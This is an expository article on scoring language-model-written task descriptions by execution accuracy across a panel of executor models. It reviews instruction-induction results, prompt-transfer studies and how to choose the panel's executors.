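# Scoring task descriptions with a panel of different language models

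## What execution accuracy measures and where the executor enters

A task description states in ordinary language what a task requires, for instance "Write the plural form of the given word." A large language model (a program that generates text in reply to a prompt) can write such a description after seeing a few examples of the task. Evaluators usually grade the description by giving it to a language model along with new inputs and counting how often that model answers correctly. The count depends on both the description and the model that tries to follow it. To try to make the score depend less on the model, an evaluator can have a panel of several different models, fixed in advance, attempt the task from the same descriptions on the same inputs, and then combine their scores.

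The *inducer* is the model that writes the description from examples. The *executor* is the model that tries to produce the right output from that description and a new input.

### The original experiment

*Instruction Induction* (Honovich, Shaham and colleagues, 2022) introduced this kind of grading with 24 tasks, ranging from spelling (return the first letter of a word) through grammar, translation and arithmetic to the sentiment of film reviews. Each task had 100 prompts, and each prompt contained five demonstrations, meaning pairs of an input and its correct output. The prompt presented these as a story about a friend who had received an instruction and five inputs and had written an output for each. It ended with "The instruction was", and the inducer completed the sentence, so each inducer produced 100 descriptions per task. Grading used a separate set of examples, 100 for most tasks,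 that did not appear in these prompts.

Their measure is *execution accuracy*. Take a description $I$ of a task $T$, an executor $M$, and $N$ held-out inputs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ with correct outputs $y_1, \dots, y_N$. Then

$$\mathrm{EA}_M(I) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathrm{Score}_T\big(M(I, x_n),\, y_n\big)$$

Here $M(I, x_n)$ is the text that the executor produces from the description and one input, with no demonstrations. $\mathrm{Score}_T$ is the task's marking rule. For most tasks the rule is exact match, which gives 1 if the output equals the correct answer and 0 otherwise. A few tasks have laxer rules, such as the formality task (rewrite a casual sentence in formal English), where an output earns partial credit for the words it shares with the reference answer. Honovich and colleagues wrote the executor's output as $I(x_n)$, with no symbol for the executor, which is unambiguous as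 long as there is only one executor.

Suppose the description is "Add 's' to the end of each word" and the inputs are *cat*, *dog*, *life* and *box*. An executor that follows it literally returns *cats*, *dogs*, *lifes* and *boxs*. Two of the four match the correct plurals, so execution accuracy is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5. A different executor infers that the task is pluralization and returns *cats*, *dogs*, *lives* and *boxes*, so the same description scores 1.0.

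The four-word test is invented, but the description is real and made up 24% of those that InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model of the time, induced for pluralization. The second executor also has a real counterpart in the one Honovich and colleagues used, which turned *life* into *lives* when asked only to add an "s".

Across the 24 tasks, InstructGPT's descriptions averaged 43.6%. A control group of people, who saw the same kind of five-example prompt, wrote descriptions that averaged 66.4%. The original GPT-3, which is as large as InstructGPT but was not trained to follow instructions, scored 6.5%, and the smaller InstructGPT models all scored below 9%. These models are obsolete, and their scores are now useful mainly for understanding the measure.

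### Comparison with reference texts

Honovich and colleagues also graded the descriptions without executing anything, by using BERTScore to compare them with descriptions that people had written. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) proposed this measure as a replacement for older ones that count shared words and phrases. In the paper's example, two of the older measures rank "people like visiting places abroad" as a closer match to "people like foreign cars" than "consumers prefer imported cars" is.

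BERTScore starts from a neural network that turns every token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector that depends on the surrounding text. Let the reference have token vectors $r_i$ and the candidate $c_j$, all of length one, so that the inner product of two vectors is their cosine similarity. Each token then pairs up with its best match on the other side:

$$R = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_i \max_j\, r_i^{\top} c_j, \qquad P = \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_j \max_i\, r_i^{\top} c_j, \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

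$R$ measures how much of the reference has a counterpart in the candidate, $P$ measures the reverse, and $F$ combines them.

College graduates wrote ten reference descriptions for each task. Honovich and colleagues checked every one by hand and discarded those that failed to describe the task, leaving the *gold descriptions*. A generated description's score was its highest $F$ against any of them. InstructGPT averaged 44.4 and the human control group 60.0. The 44.4 is close to the 43.6 for execution only by coincidence, since the first measures similarity between texts and the second the share of correct answers. The similarity score can also be negative. Zhang and colleagues offer a rescaling that places randomly paired sentences at about zero, which presumably explains the smallest GPT-3's average of −7.7.

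BERTScore and execution accuracy can differ widely when a description is phrased as an instruction but doesn't specify the task. GPT-3 often produced "Write an output for every input". Its BERTScore is misleadingly high because, like many gold descriptions, it is an imperative sentence about inputs and outputs, but an executor can do almost nothing with it. A single wrong word should have the same effect. If the task were to extract the second letter, "Extract the first letter" would keep most of its similarity to the gold description but lose nearly all of its execution accuracy. BERTScore does have the advantage of not needing an executor.

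### The choice of executor

Execution accuracy can't be computed until someone picks the executor model $M$. Honovich and colleagues picked the largest InstructGPT, which was also their best model at inducing instructions. They conceded that this "might bias results towards its own generations", but defended the choice because no other model in their preliminary trials followed instructions as well. That was a fair defence in 2022, but it is much weaker now. When Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) returned to instruction induction in *Strategy-Induct*, they could run 18 models.

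The executor also made mistakes when the description was correct. To allow for this, Honovich and colleagues ran the gold descriptions through the same executor and used the resulting score as an approximate ceiling. On some tasks, though, the control group's unchecked descriptions scored higher than the verified ones, which they attributed to variance in the executor.

A low score has three possible causes, and one is that the description is wrong. When the task was to turn active sentences into passive ones, 98% of InstructGPT's descriptions were instructions to reverse the order of subject and object. Doing this to "The authors supported the scientist" gives "The scientist supported the authors", which is still active and makes a different claim. The executor followed the description correctly, so the low score reflects an error in the description.

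Sometimes a description is correct on one reading, but the executor follows another. For antonyms, 60% of InstructGPT's descriptions were "Reverse the input". Reversing the meaning of *won* gives the correct answer, *lost*, but the executor reversed the letters. One could call this description wrong rather than unclear, and the line between the two depends on who has to follow the text.

Sometimes the executor can't do the task. Given five examples, InstructGPT returned the second letter of a word correctly only 34% of the time, although every person in a parallel check could state the task from five examples. That test used examples instead of a description, so the result can't be used to predict execution accuracy exactly. But if a flawless description of the task had scored around 34%, the score would not have been evidence against the description.

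High scores can also mislead. Sometimes the executor guesses the task, as with *lives*. For the passive task, GPT-3 produced the fragment "The friend wrote the following output:" 24% of the time. The fragment contains no information about the task, but it apparently prompted the executor to rephrase many inputs in the passive. GPT-3's descriptions had a higher execution accuracy on this task than InstructGPT's, even though they were entirely unrelated to it.

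Webson, Loo and colleagues (2023), in *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?*, found that people given irrelevant instructions ignored them and did well on the underlying task, much as models do. But people faithfully followed deliberately misleading instructions, while models did not. *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* (2021) studied models that learn from examples under a prompt, and found that most of the models it tested were insensitive to whether the prompt was instructive or irrelevant. If today's executors still behave like this, a wrong description will hurt a human reader's performance more than the executor's, and execution accuracy will overrate the description.

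A description can also get an undeserved high score if the inducer and executor share habits of wording, as Honovich and colleagues worried. The evidence on this is thin and somewhat against a simple effect. Chen and colleagues had models follow instructions that other models had induced from example questions without answers. On 23 reasoning tasks, GPT-4o gained 3.53 percentage points over its baseline with its own instructions, 4.63 with those of Mistral Large 2 and 5.62 with those of Gemini 2.0 Pro Exp. Its own wording was therefore no great help, but the other two models may just have written better instructions, which could hide a real advantage from familiar wording.

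*DynamicMCPBench* (2026), which is less closely related, tests agents that operate live software tools, using tasks written by several model families. On average, models did only 0.5 points better on tasks from their own family, but two models gained more than 25 points and two others lost more than 18. These results concern tasks rather than descriptions and don't isolate the effect of wording, but they are a reason to check each pairing of inducer and executor separately.

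### The panel as a table

A panel of $K$ executors turns the single score of a description into a row of $K$ scores. Write $s_{ij} = \mathrm{EA}_{M_j}(I_i)$ for the execution accuracy of description $i$ under executor $j$. Descriptions are the rows, executors the columns, and every cell rests on the same held-out inputs. With invented numbers for pluralization:

| Description | Executor A | Executor B | Executor C |
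|---|---|---|---|
| Write the plural form of the given word. | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.55 |
| Add "s" to the end of each word. | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.50 |
| Write an output for every input. | 0.31 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Executor A's scores alone would suggest that the top two descriptions are about equally good, but Executor B, which follows instructions literally, gives them clearly different scores. Executor C scores only 0.55 on an accurate description, so its 0.50 in the next row is weak evidence of a flaw in that description. The description in the bottom row has no content, so A's 0.31 there suggests that it guesses plurals from the bare nouns. It is useful to add rows for a gold description and an empty one, because they show roughly how high and how low each executor's scores can go. An evaluator can use both to correct that executor's other scores.

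The table also makes it possible to look for the advantage of familiar wording. Let models $a$ and $b$ each write a description and each execute both. With the inducer as the first subscript and the executor as the second, compute

$$(s_{aa} - s_{ba}) - (s_{ab} - s_{bb})$$

If one description is better than the other by the same amount under both executors, that amount cancels, leaving the sum of the two models' advantages on their own wording. With a single executor, we can calculate only the first bracket, so GPT-4o's result supports only limited conclusions.

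Adding more executors to the panel does not remove some scoring errors. If all the executors can guess the task from its inputs, an empty description will score well with every one of them. A wrong description and an unclear one may also get similar scores across the panel, and someone then has to read the description to tell which it is.

### Executors, judges and simulators

Few studies have run exactly this kind of panel, and much of the relevant evidence concerns models in two related roles. A *judge* rates or labels a text without carrying out the task it describes. For example, a judge might give "Add 's' to the end of each word" three points out of five without pluralizing any words. A judge can therefore overrate a fluent description that doesn't work, and an executor can fail on one that any judge would approve.

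Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, found that a panel of smaller judges from different model families did better than one large judge, at less than a seventh of the cost. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), however, found that nine judges from seven families made such similar errors that they carried only about as much information as two independent ones. Executors do different work from judges, so their errors may not overlap to the same degree.

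A *simulator* is a model or person who reads an explanation and predicts what another model will output. Unlike an executor, a simulator is correct when it matches the other model's output, even if that output is wrong. If the other model writes *lifes*, a simulator must predict *lifes*, while an executor must write *lives*. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions of the test. In forward simulation, the simulator receives an input with an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, it first sees an input, its output and the explanation, and then predicts the output for a changed input. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) calls models that make such predictions "LLM judges", but they are simulators in the sense used here.

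Simulators can also score well by guessing. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, tested them on text classification, using inputs chosen so that the model under study was right on exactly half. A simulator that always gave the true label would score 0.5. Given only the task description and class names, with no explanation, simulators scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Even a simulator that matches all of the model's correct answers must also match at least 40% of its errors to reach 0.7 (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). Adding explanations helped little for three of the four simulators, while the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, showed the reverse pattern. Crediting a text with an executor's accuracy therefore requires first measuring how accurate the executor is without the text.

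Another of their findings does not transfer to task descriptions. When they replaced the class names with labels such as "Class_1", a sham explanation that only revealed which class each label stood for beat all the genuine explanation methods of its type. Revealing this is cheating when explaining a model's behaviour, but it is a necessary part of a task description, since an executor that doesn't know what "Class_1" stands for can't do the task.

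In some studies, the models don't fit a single role. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?*, took one model's written reasoning, removed any stated answer, and gave the rest to other models working on the same problem. On medical calculations, agreement between models rose from 25% to 66%, but some of that agreement was on the same wrong answer. The receiving models attempt the task, as executors do, but the text guides them through one problem and doesn't describe a task for use on new inputs. Pal and colleagues also used eight of the original instruction-induction tasks and twelve new ones. For these, the models had to write an instruction, which the researchers graded with BERTScore. In that half of the study, the receiving models were therefore inducers, and the researchers didn't measure execution accuracy.

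## How far a description's score changes from one executor to another

A *transfer table* shows how texts chosen with one model perform on others. Like the panel table above, it has texts in the rows and executors in the columns, but each text was chosen by testing it against alternatives on one model. Most published transfer tables contain *optimized prompts* rather than task descriptions. To optimize a prompt, a program proposes many versions, tries them on training questions with one model, and keeps the best. The chosen prompt may contain advice, formatting rules and worked examples as well as a statement of the task.

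### Level effects and ranking effects

Some executors are better at a task and score higher with every description. This *level effect* doesn't change the order of the descriptions, so it does no harm as long as every description is scored with the same executors. A *ranking effect* occurs when one executor does better with description 1 and another does better with description 2. The choice of executor then decides which description scores higher, which is the problem a panel has to deal with.

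The two effects can be separated by splitting each score $s_{ij}$ (description $i$, executor $j$) into four parts:

$$s_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + c_{ij}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the whole table, $a_i$ is how far description $i$ lies above or below that average across all executors, and $b_j$ is the same for executor $j$, in other words its level. The remainder $c_{ij}$ is whatever is peculiar to that description on that executor. Now compare descriptions $i$ and $k$ on one executor:

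$$s_{ij} - s_{kj} = (a_i - a_k) + (c_{ij} - c_{kj})$$

The level $b_j$ cancels, so two executors can rank the descriptions differently only if the $c$ terms differ by enough to outweigh the difference in average quality.

Not everything in $c_{ij}$ changes the order of the descriptions. If an executor is so good that all its scores are close to 100%, the gaps between descriptions shrink, but the order can stay the same. $c_{ij}$ also includes measurement error, because each score is based on a limited number of questions. This error can make two equally good descriptions swap order from one executor to another.

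### Five prompts on five models

In *PMPO*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) optimized a prompt on each of five open models, keeping the wording under which the model gave the correct answers the highest probability. They then ran every prompt on every model. The task was Navigate, from the BIG-Bench Hard collection of reasoning tests, in which the model must decide whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. The table below transposes their results to match the layout used here and adds averages.

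| Prompt optimized on | Run on Qwen2.5-0.5B | DeepSeek-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.580 | 0.612 | 0.708 | 0.912 | 0.972 | 0.757 |
| DeepSeek-1.5B | 0.568 | 0.772 | 0.792 | 0.948 | 0.948 | 0.806 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.464 | 0.700 | 0.800 | 0.896 | 0.952 | 0.762 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.500 | 0.640 | 0.852 | 0.960 | 0.972 | 0.785 |
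| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.580 | 0.584 | 0.860 | 0.956 | 0.980 | 0.792 |
| Mean | 0.538 | 0.662 | 0.802 | 0.934 | 0.965 | 0.780 |

The executors' averages span 43 percentage points, and the prompts' averages span 5. By the formula above, the level effect accounts for 93% of the table's variance, the prompts' average quality for 1% and the remainder for 6%. Most of the variation is therefore harmless, but the remainder is about five times as large as the differences in average quality. The scores are all multiples of 0.004, which is consistent with 250 questions. With that many questions, chance would account for only about a fifth of the remainder.

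The effect on rankings is clearest between the executors DeepSeek-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B. The prompt from Qwen2.5-32B ranks first of the five on Llama and last on DeepSeek. Seven of the ten pairs of prompts change order between these two executors. DeepSeek's prompt has the highest average over all five executors, at 0.806. Without DeepSeek-1.5B in the panel, the prompt from Qwen2.5-32B leads by 0.844 to 0.814.

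All five prompts tested by Zhao and colleagues score highest on Qwen2.5-32B (tied with the 14B model in one case) because that model is the best at the task, regardless of where the prompt came from. Their conclusion that prompts "consistently perform best on the originating model" is therefore wrong, taken literally, for four of the five.

They probably meant that each model does best with its own prompt, which requires comparing scores within a column. Four of the five models fit this claim, if a tie counts, but the support is weak because only DeepSeek-1.5B does clearly better with its own prompt, by about 18 questions. The two largest models do better by only one question and two questions, and Qwen2.5-0.5B only ties, at a score not far above guessing on a yes/no task. The exception is Llama-3.1-8B, which scores 0.800 with its own prompt, 0.852 with Qwen2.5-14B's and 0.860 with Qwen2.5-32B's.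 Its shortfall of about 15 questions could still be chance.

### Chess puzzles

Another way to remove the level effect is to compare each executor with itself. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,118 chess puzzles, half for optimization and half for testing. Eight models started from the same instruction, "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move." Their accuracy with it ranged from 5.84% for GPT-4o Mini to 31.90% for Muse Spark 1.2. Six optimizers then searched for a better instruction for each model.

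Lesort and colleagues took the best prompt from each of seven models and ran it unchanged on each of the other seven models in the study, giving 49 pairs of source and recipient. The eighth model, GPT-5.6 Luna, was only a recipient because its optimizers had found nothing better than the starting instruction. Each result is the change in the recipient's accuracy compared with the starting instruction.

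Accuracy rose in 31 pairs, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two, whereas a given prompt would have changed accuracy by the same amount on every model if the models differed only in overall accuracy. The simplest ranking effect occurs when a prompt beats the starting instruction on one model and loses to it on another.

Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most from its own prompt, improving by an average of 7.57 points with its best optimizer. Yet the prompt chosen for Flash Lite lowered the scores of five of the seven other models. The prompt that transferred best was the one for Jev 1.13, a service that picks from a list of options instead of writing text. Jev was one of the weakest models, solving 7.27% of the puzzles at the start, but its prompt raised the scores of all seven others by between 0.18 and 3.10 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained the most from Jev's prompt, going from 14.49% to 17.59%,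 which is more than any optimizer achieved by working on DeepSeek directly.

With 559 test puzzles, a change of 0.18 points is a single puzzle, so at least one of the seven improvements is too small to mean anything. Lesort and colleagues also chose each model's prompt by its accuracy on the same test puzzles. Picking the highest of many noisy scores tends to favor a lucky prompt, so some of a prompt's advantage on the model it was chosen for would probably disappear on new puzzles, even with the same model. That bias can make a prompt look more model-specific than it is, but it can't easily explain why a prompt would lower five other models' scores below their starting points.

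The content of the prompts may explain more. The optimizer that worked best on Flash Lite produced prompts that were about 78% worked examples by length, and the rest was chess advice. Solved positions can help a model for reasons unrelated to how well the text states the task.

### Small average effects and different responses

The changes were smaller on a language task. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether researchers can explain a closed model's behaviour by studying an open model instead. In a side experiment, they optimized a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a user's message) for each of eleven models from four families, then ran the models with each other's prompts. The test used 400 items from ANLI R3, a deliberately difficult set that asks whether a statement follows from a passage, contradicts it, or does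 neither.

Using another model's prompt lowered a model's accuracy by 1.4% on average. Chlenski and colleagues describe transfer as mostly neutral or negative, and stress that it depends on direction: giving model A's prompt to B has a different effect from giving B's to A. This asymmetry is less surprising than it sounds, because the two cases involve different prompts and different executors. On average, a model gave the same answer under a borrowed prompt as under its original one for 90.4% of items, so about 38 of 400 answers changed. Even if all 38 had switched between right and wrong, the standard error of a single entry in a table of these accuracy changes would be about 1.5 points, so most small entries are not very informative.

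A related test in the same study is more informative for panels. Chlenski and colleagues gave all eleven models the same ten alternative prompts and measured how far each prompt shifted a model's leaning towards one answer over another on every item. One model's shifts barely predicted another's. The average squared correlation between pairs of models was 0.092, where 0 means no prediction and 1 means perfect prediction.

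In the most striking pair, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the squared correlation between the models' leanings under the same prompts was 0.840, so they mostly favoured the same answers to the same degree. But the correlation between their shifts was only 0.095. Two executors whose answers look almost interchangeable may therefore respond quite differently to a change in wording, which is the response that matters when an evaluator compares descriptions.

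Their rankings of whole prompts could still be more closely related, because this measure concerns single items, where random variation is large, while execution accuracy averages over many items. The shifts may also have been small. Still, the result suggests that agreement between two executors' answers is a poor reason to drop one from a panel.

### Prompts trimmed to fit one model

The most extreme ranking effects come from an experiment whose design makes them almost inevitable. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) started with a 1,749-character prompt that used examples to teach a model to turn programming requests into lists of requirements and logical formulas. Their program deleted pieces of the prompt until it could remove nothing more, keeping a deletion only if the model still gave the same result on two test requests. They did this separately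 for each of six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, then ran each model ten times on the other models' shortened prompts.

With output randomness set to zero, 22 of the 30 pairings produced usable output, averaging 78.1% accuracy. If the eight failures count as zero, the average over all 30 drops to about 57%. The clearest ranking effect came from the prompt trimmed for Qwen-2.5-32b, which was perfect on that model but produced nothing usable on any of the other five. A second run with more randomness happened to stop trimming earlier, leaving a prompt of about 97 tokens instead of 63. This longer prompt worked on all five other models, averaging 93.4%.

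Sometimes a foreign prompt was better. Qwen-2.5-72b reached 90.8% with its own shortened prompt and 100% with those of three other models.

The trimmed text was no longer an ordinary task description. In the example Alfageeh and colleagues print, the program deleted the sentence describing the task and kept fragments of the worked examples. Their score is also based on only two requests. Still, the mechanism should apply to descriptions. A text that is barely sufficient for one executor may leave out what that executor would have guessed anyway.

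### When a prompt does transfer

The best evidence that transfer can work comes from *Optimize Cheap, Deploy Strong* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026). Optimizing a prompt means running a model thousands of times, so to save money they searched for the best prompt on a cheap model and then used it on a more expensive one. They compared it with a prompt optimized on the expensive model itself. Over four tasks and eleven models, the prompt from the cheap model did as well or better in 36 of 48 comparisons. Relative to the other prompt's score, it scored 2.8% higher on average and about 6% lower in the worst cases.

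Oved and colleagues also found that their cheaply optimized prompts scored higher after moving to stronger models in all twelve combinations of task and model family. The increase alone is almost no evidence about the quality of the prompts, since a stronger model would score higher with nearly any text. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the unoptimized starting prompt scored 41.5% on GPT-4.1 nano, 58.8% on GPT-4.1 mini and 72.1% on GPT-5.6 Luna, and every optimized prompt scored within about four points of the starting prompt on the same model. Oved and colleagues acknowledge that the size of such increases mostly reflects the stronger model's own ability. The useful comparison is between a transferred prompt and one optimized on the target model, because both run on the same executor.

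Even that comparison changes two things at once. The cheap search used a cheap model to test the prompts but a strong one to rewrite them, while the search on the expensive model used the same model for both. Oved and colleagues separated the two roles on IFBench, a test of following detailed instructions. The scores below are the percentages of instructions that Claude Haiku 4.5 satisfied with each resulting prompt, averaged over three runs.

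| Model that rewrote the prompt | Tested on GPT-4.1 nano during the search | Tested on Claude Haiku 4.5 during the search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.5 | 47.1 |
| Claude Sonnet-5 | 54.6 | 56.0 |

When the stronger model rewrote the prompts, testing them on an executor other than the target model lowered the score by only 1.4 points. With the weaker writer the drop was 7.6 points, although those runs varied so much that the figure is very rough. The choice of writer mattered more than the choice of model for testing. In instruction induction the inducer is the writer, so descriptions from a strong inducer may lose less when the executor changes, but this evidence comes from only one task and one target model.

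Oved and colleagues think explicitness is the reason. A weak executor makes mistakes when a prompt leaves something unsaid, so the writer has to spell out constraints and edge cases, and a stronger executor can use these too. Prompts from the searches with a weak executor were a median of 29% longer and contained more direct orders and prohibitions. The researchers concede that this is only a correlation and that the strong writer could be the cause. The trimmed prompts fit this explanation, since the versions that kept more of their text generally worked on more models.

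Other results on moving prompts from weak to strong models are mixed. Zhao and colleagues report that the Navigate prompt from Qwen2.5-32B also improved GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o. In the chess study, Jev's prompt helped much stronger models, but Flash Lite's mostly did harm.

### Rankings of methods

The best method of producing descriptions can also depend on the executor, so a comparison of methods on one model may not hold on another. In the chess study, the optimizer MIPROv2 gained 6.68 points on Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, while another optimizer, GEPA, gained 0.71. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, GEPA gained 1.79 points and MIPROv2 gained none.

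*InstructEval* (Ajith, Pan and colleagues, 2023) was an early study to address such questions with many models. It compared seven ways of choosing an instruction, using 13 open models from four families and nine tasks. Instructions carefully written by people, and even generic ones with no information about the task, often did better overall than those from automatic induction methods. The generic instructions may have done so well because the suite was designed for models that also see worked examples in the prompt, and these already convey the task. Under the stricter test used here, the executor sees only the description, so an instruction with no information about the task should usually fail. The study's design is still useful here, because winning across 13 executors is much stronger evidence that a method is good than winning on the model its inventors used.

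### How much carries over to induced descriptions

None of the transfer tables above contains descriptions that a model wrote purely from input-output examples. The chess prompts include strategy and solved positions, and some of the optimizers added formatting rules or told the model to adopt a role. Oved and colleagues found answers from the validation questions copied into their prompts. A formatting rule can raise one executor's score by making its answers readable to the marking program, and do nothing for another that already answers in the right format. The table would show this as a ranking effect, even though neither executor understood the task better.

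*InstructEval* covers induced instructions, but mostly to compare methods. The closest result on individual texts comes from Chen and colleagues, who compared instructions from three models. They used GPT-4o as the only executor, so their result can't show whether the ranking would change with a different executor.

When induced descriptions differ greatly in quality, their order probably changes less often between executors than these tables suggest. Each prompt in a transfer table scored best on the executor it was optimized for, so the prompts tend to be close in average quality, and a small peculiarity of one executor is enough to reorder them. Induced descriptions range from accurate to uninformative, and almost any competent executor should score "Write the plural form of the given word" above "Write an output for every input". The order of two decent descriptions may depend on the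 executor as much as the order of optimized prompts does.

Scores for ambiguous descriptions could vary even more between executors. An optimized prompt has at least done well in repeated tests on one model, whereas nobody has tested an induced description before it is scored. The antonym description "Reverse the input" could score near 100% on one executor and near zero on another, a larger difference than any in the Navigate table.

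## Choosing the panel

The executors in a panel determine what its score means, so an evaluator should choose them before seeing how any of the descriptions under test perform. The first choice is the purpose of the score, and each choice limits the next.

### Whose understanding the score stands for

If a company will only ever run its descriptions on Claude Haiku 4.5, it should score them on that model alone, because other executors would add peculiarities that don't matter to it. A panel is useful when the evaluator can't test the intended readers directly, which might be because they are people, models that don't exist yet, or whatever models customers choose.

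The right panel depends on who will read the task descriptions. On an object-counting task, Chen and colleagues found that Mistral Nemo, Mistral Small and Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B tended to classify the objects instead of counting them. A developer who deploys small models needs a score that reflects such misreadings. They matter much less to someone checking whether a person could follow the description, since few people would make that mistake.

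The purpose also affects what a margin of error can cover. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats test items, prompt wordings and repeated runs as random samples, so their errors shrink as an evaluator averages over more of them. It treats the model as a fixed choice, whose effect shrinks only if the evaluator repeats the work with other models. Anyone who claims that a description works for "current models in general" is treating the executors as a sample of those models. Nobody draws executors at random, so the standard errors below are reliable only to the extent that the panel resembles the group it represents.

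### Executors that can't do the task

An executor that fails even with a gold description can't separate good descriptions from bad ones. In one of Chen and colleagues' tasks, models had to decode a word by moving each letter back a fixed number of places in the alphabet. Mistral Nemo 12B got at most 0.48% of the words right with any of the four prompting methods. In a panel of five, such an executor would add nearly the same amount to every description's total. The panel mean would still rank the descriptions correctly, but the differences between their scores would shrink by a fifth, and a fifth of the calls would be wasted. The panel minimum would be close to zero for every description, so it couldn't be used to rank them.

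General ability is a poor guide to which executors will fail. Given only a short phrase naming the task, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 79.5% and 78.7% on Chen and colleagues' set of 23 reasoning tasks, but 77.4% and 6.9% on the cipher. The evaluator therefore has to screen every executor on every task. It's also worth reading some of the failed outputs before dropping an executor, because a more tolerant marking program might accept answers that were only formatted incorrectly. GPT o3-mini at its highest reasoning effort solved 98.4% of the ciphers with the short phrase but 24.6% with a method that asked for a strategy first, and Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to incorrectly formatted answers.

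An executor that does equally well without any description is just as uninformative. Executors should therefore be screened on the gap between their scores with the gold description and with no description. With 100 inputs, the standard error of a difference between two scores is at most about 0.07, so a gap of 0.2, roughly three standard errors, is a sensible minimum. The screening should use only those two scores, because dropping executors after seeing how they scored the induced descriptions can bias the result, even unintentionally.

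### The inducer and its relatives

A model that helped to produce a description shouldn't also grade it. The reason is clearest when the description was tested and revised on that model. In *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks*, Faisal, Devanbu and Ahmed (2026) collected cases in which four small models changed from a wrong answer to a right one, or the reverse, when they reasoned at length. Two larger models diagnosed these cases and condensed the lessons into about 56 tokens of advice. On new examples from four programming tasks, the advice raised accuracy by an average of 3.5 points on the model whose errors it came from and 1.3 points on the other three.

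The advantage in this experiment comes from fitting the advice to one model's mistakes. It can't come from a model recognizing its own wording, because the writer, GPT-5.4, never acted as an executor. An evaluator should therefore exclude every model used to diagnose, test or select the descriptions, as well as the one that wrote them. If a panel of five included the source model, the extra 2.2 points would raise the panel mean by about 0.4, which could still decide a close comparison.

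Sometimes a bigger problem is that testing a prompt only on the model used to tune it can hide a failure on another model. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) tuned prompts for correcting grammar, trying about a hundred candidates per model. It scored them with $F_{0.5}$, which combines the share of a model's corrections that are right with the share of errors it finds, and gives more weight to the first. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 50.74 to 52.28 with the prompt tuned for it, but fell to 23.64 with the prompt tuned for Gemini. The small gain could be partly luck, since the evaluation used the same data as the selection, but the drop is far too large for that, and running the prompts only on Gemini would have missed it.

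When a model writes a description from examples and nobody tunes it, there is less reason to worry about including the inducer in the panel. As described above, GPT-4o did better with two other models' instructions than with its own. Chen and colleagues found that o3-mini, at low and medium reasoning effort, also gained more from Llama 3.1 405B's instructions than from its own. Still, leaving out the inducer removes a possible objection to the result and shrinks the panel by one executor.

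The case for leaving out the rest of the inducer's family is mostly indirect. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used one model's answers as the answer key for judging other models. The judges overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company, because a shared mistake counted as a correct answer. Executors can't make this error, since their outputs are scored against a fixed answer key. But a model from the inducer's family might share its reading of an ambiguous phrase. If the inducer writes "Reverse the input" for antonyms, a related model may be unusually likely to reverse the meaning rather than the letters, which would make the description look clearer than it is.

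If the evaluation compares several inducers, none of them can be on the panel for any description. If each inducer were left out only when its own descriptions were scored, different panels would score different descriptions, and differences in the executors' overall scores would no longer cancel out. In the Navigate table above, removing Qwen2.5-32B, the strongest executor, lowers the average over all prompts from 0.780 to 0.734. Its own descriptions would be marked down by that amount, which is nearly as large as the gap between the best and worst prompts.

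### Size and family

The effect of detail varies with the executor's size. In Chen and colleagues' tests, instructions written by GPT-4o raised Llama 3.1 8B's score by 7.88 points, the 70B version's by 5.33 and the 405B version's by 3.95. More detail doesn't always help a small model, though. Instructions from Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking improved most models' results but made Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite's worse, possibly because they contained too many steps. Using only large executors would hide that problem, while using only small ones could inflate scores for explanations that larger models don't need.

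Kim and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on whether different families make different mistakes. They used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions from HELM, a leaderboard at Stanford. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The average was 42.3% on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 60% on HELM, compared with the 12.7% and 33.3% expected if models chose randomly among the wrong answers. In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fit job descriptions, and their deviations from human ratings were also correlated.

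Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often, but the effect was smaller than one might hope. On the Hugging Face data, a shared company raised the agreement rate by 6.6 points and a shared architecture by 7.6. On HELM, a shared company added only 2.2 points, while two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often than an average pair. A Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly known connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed.

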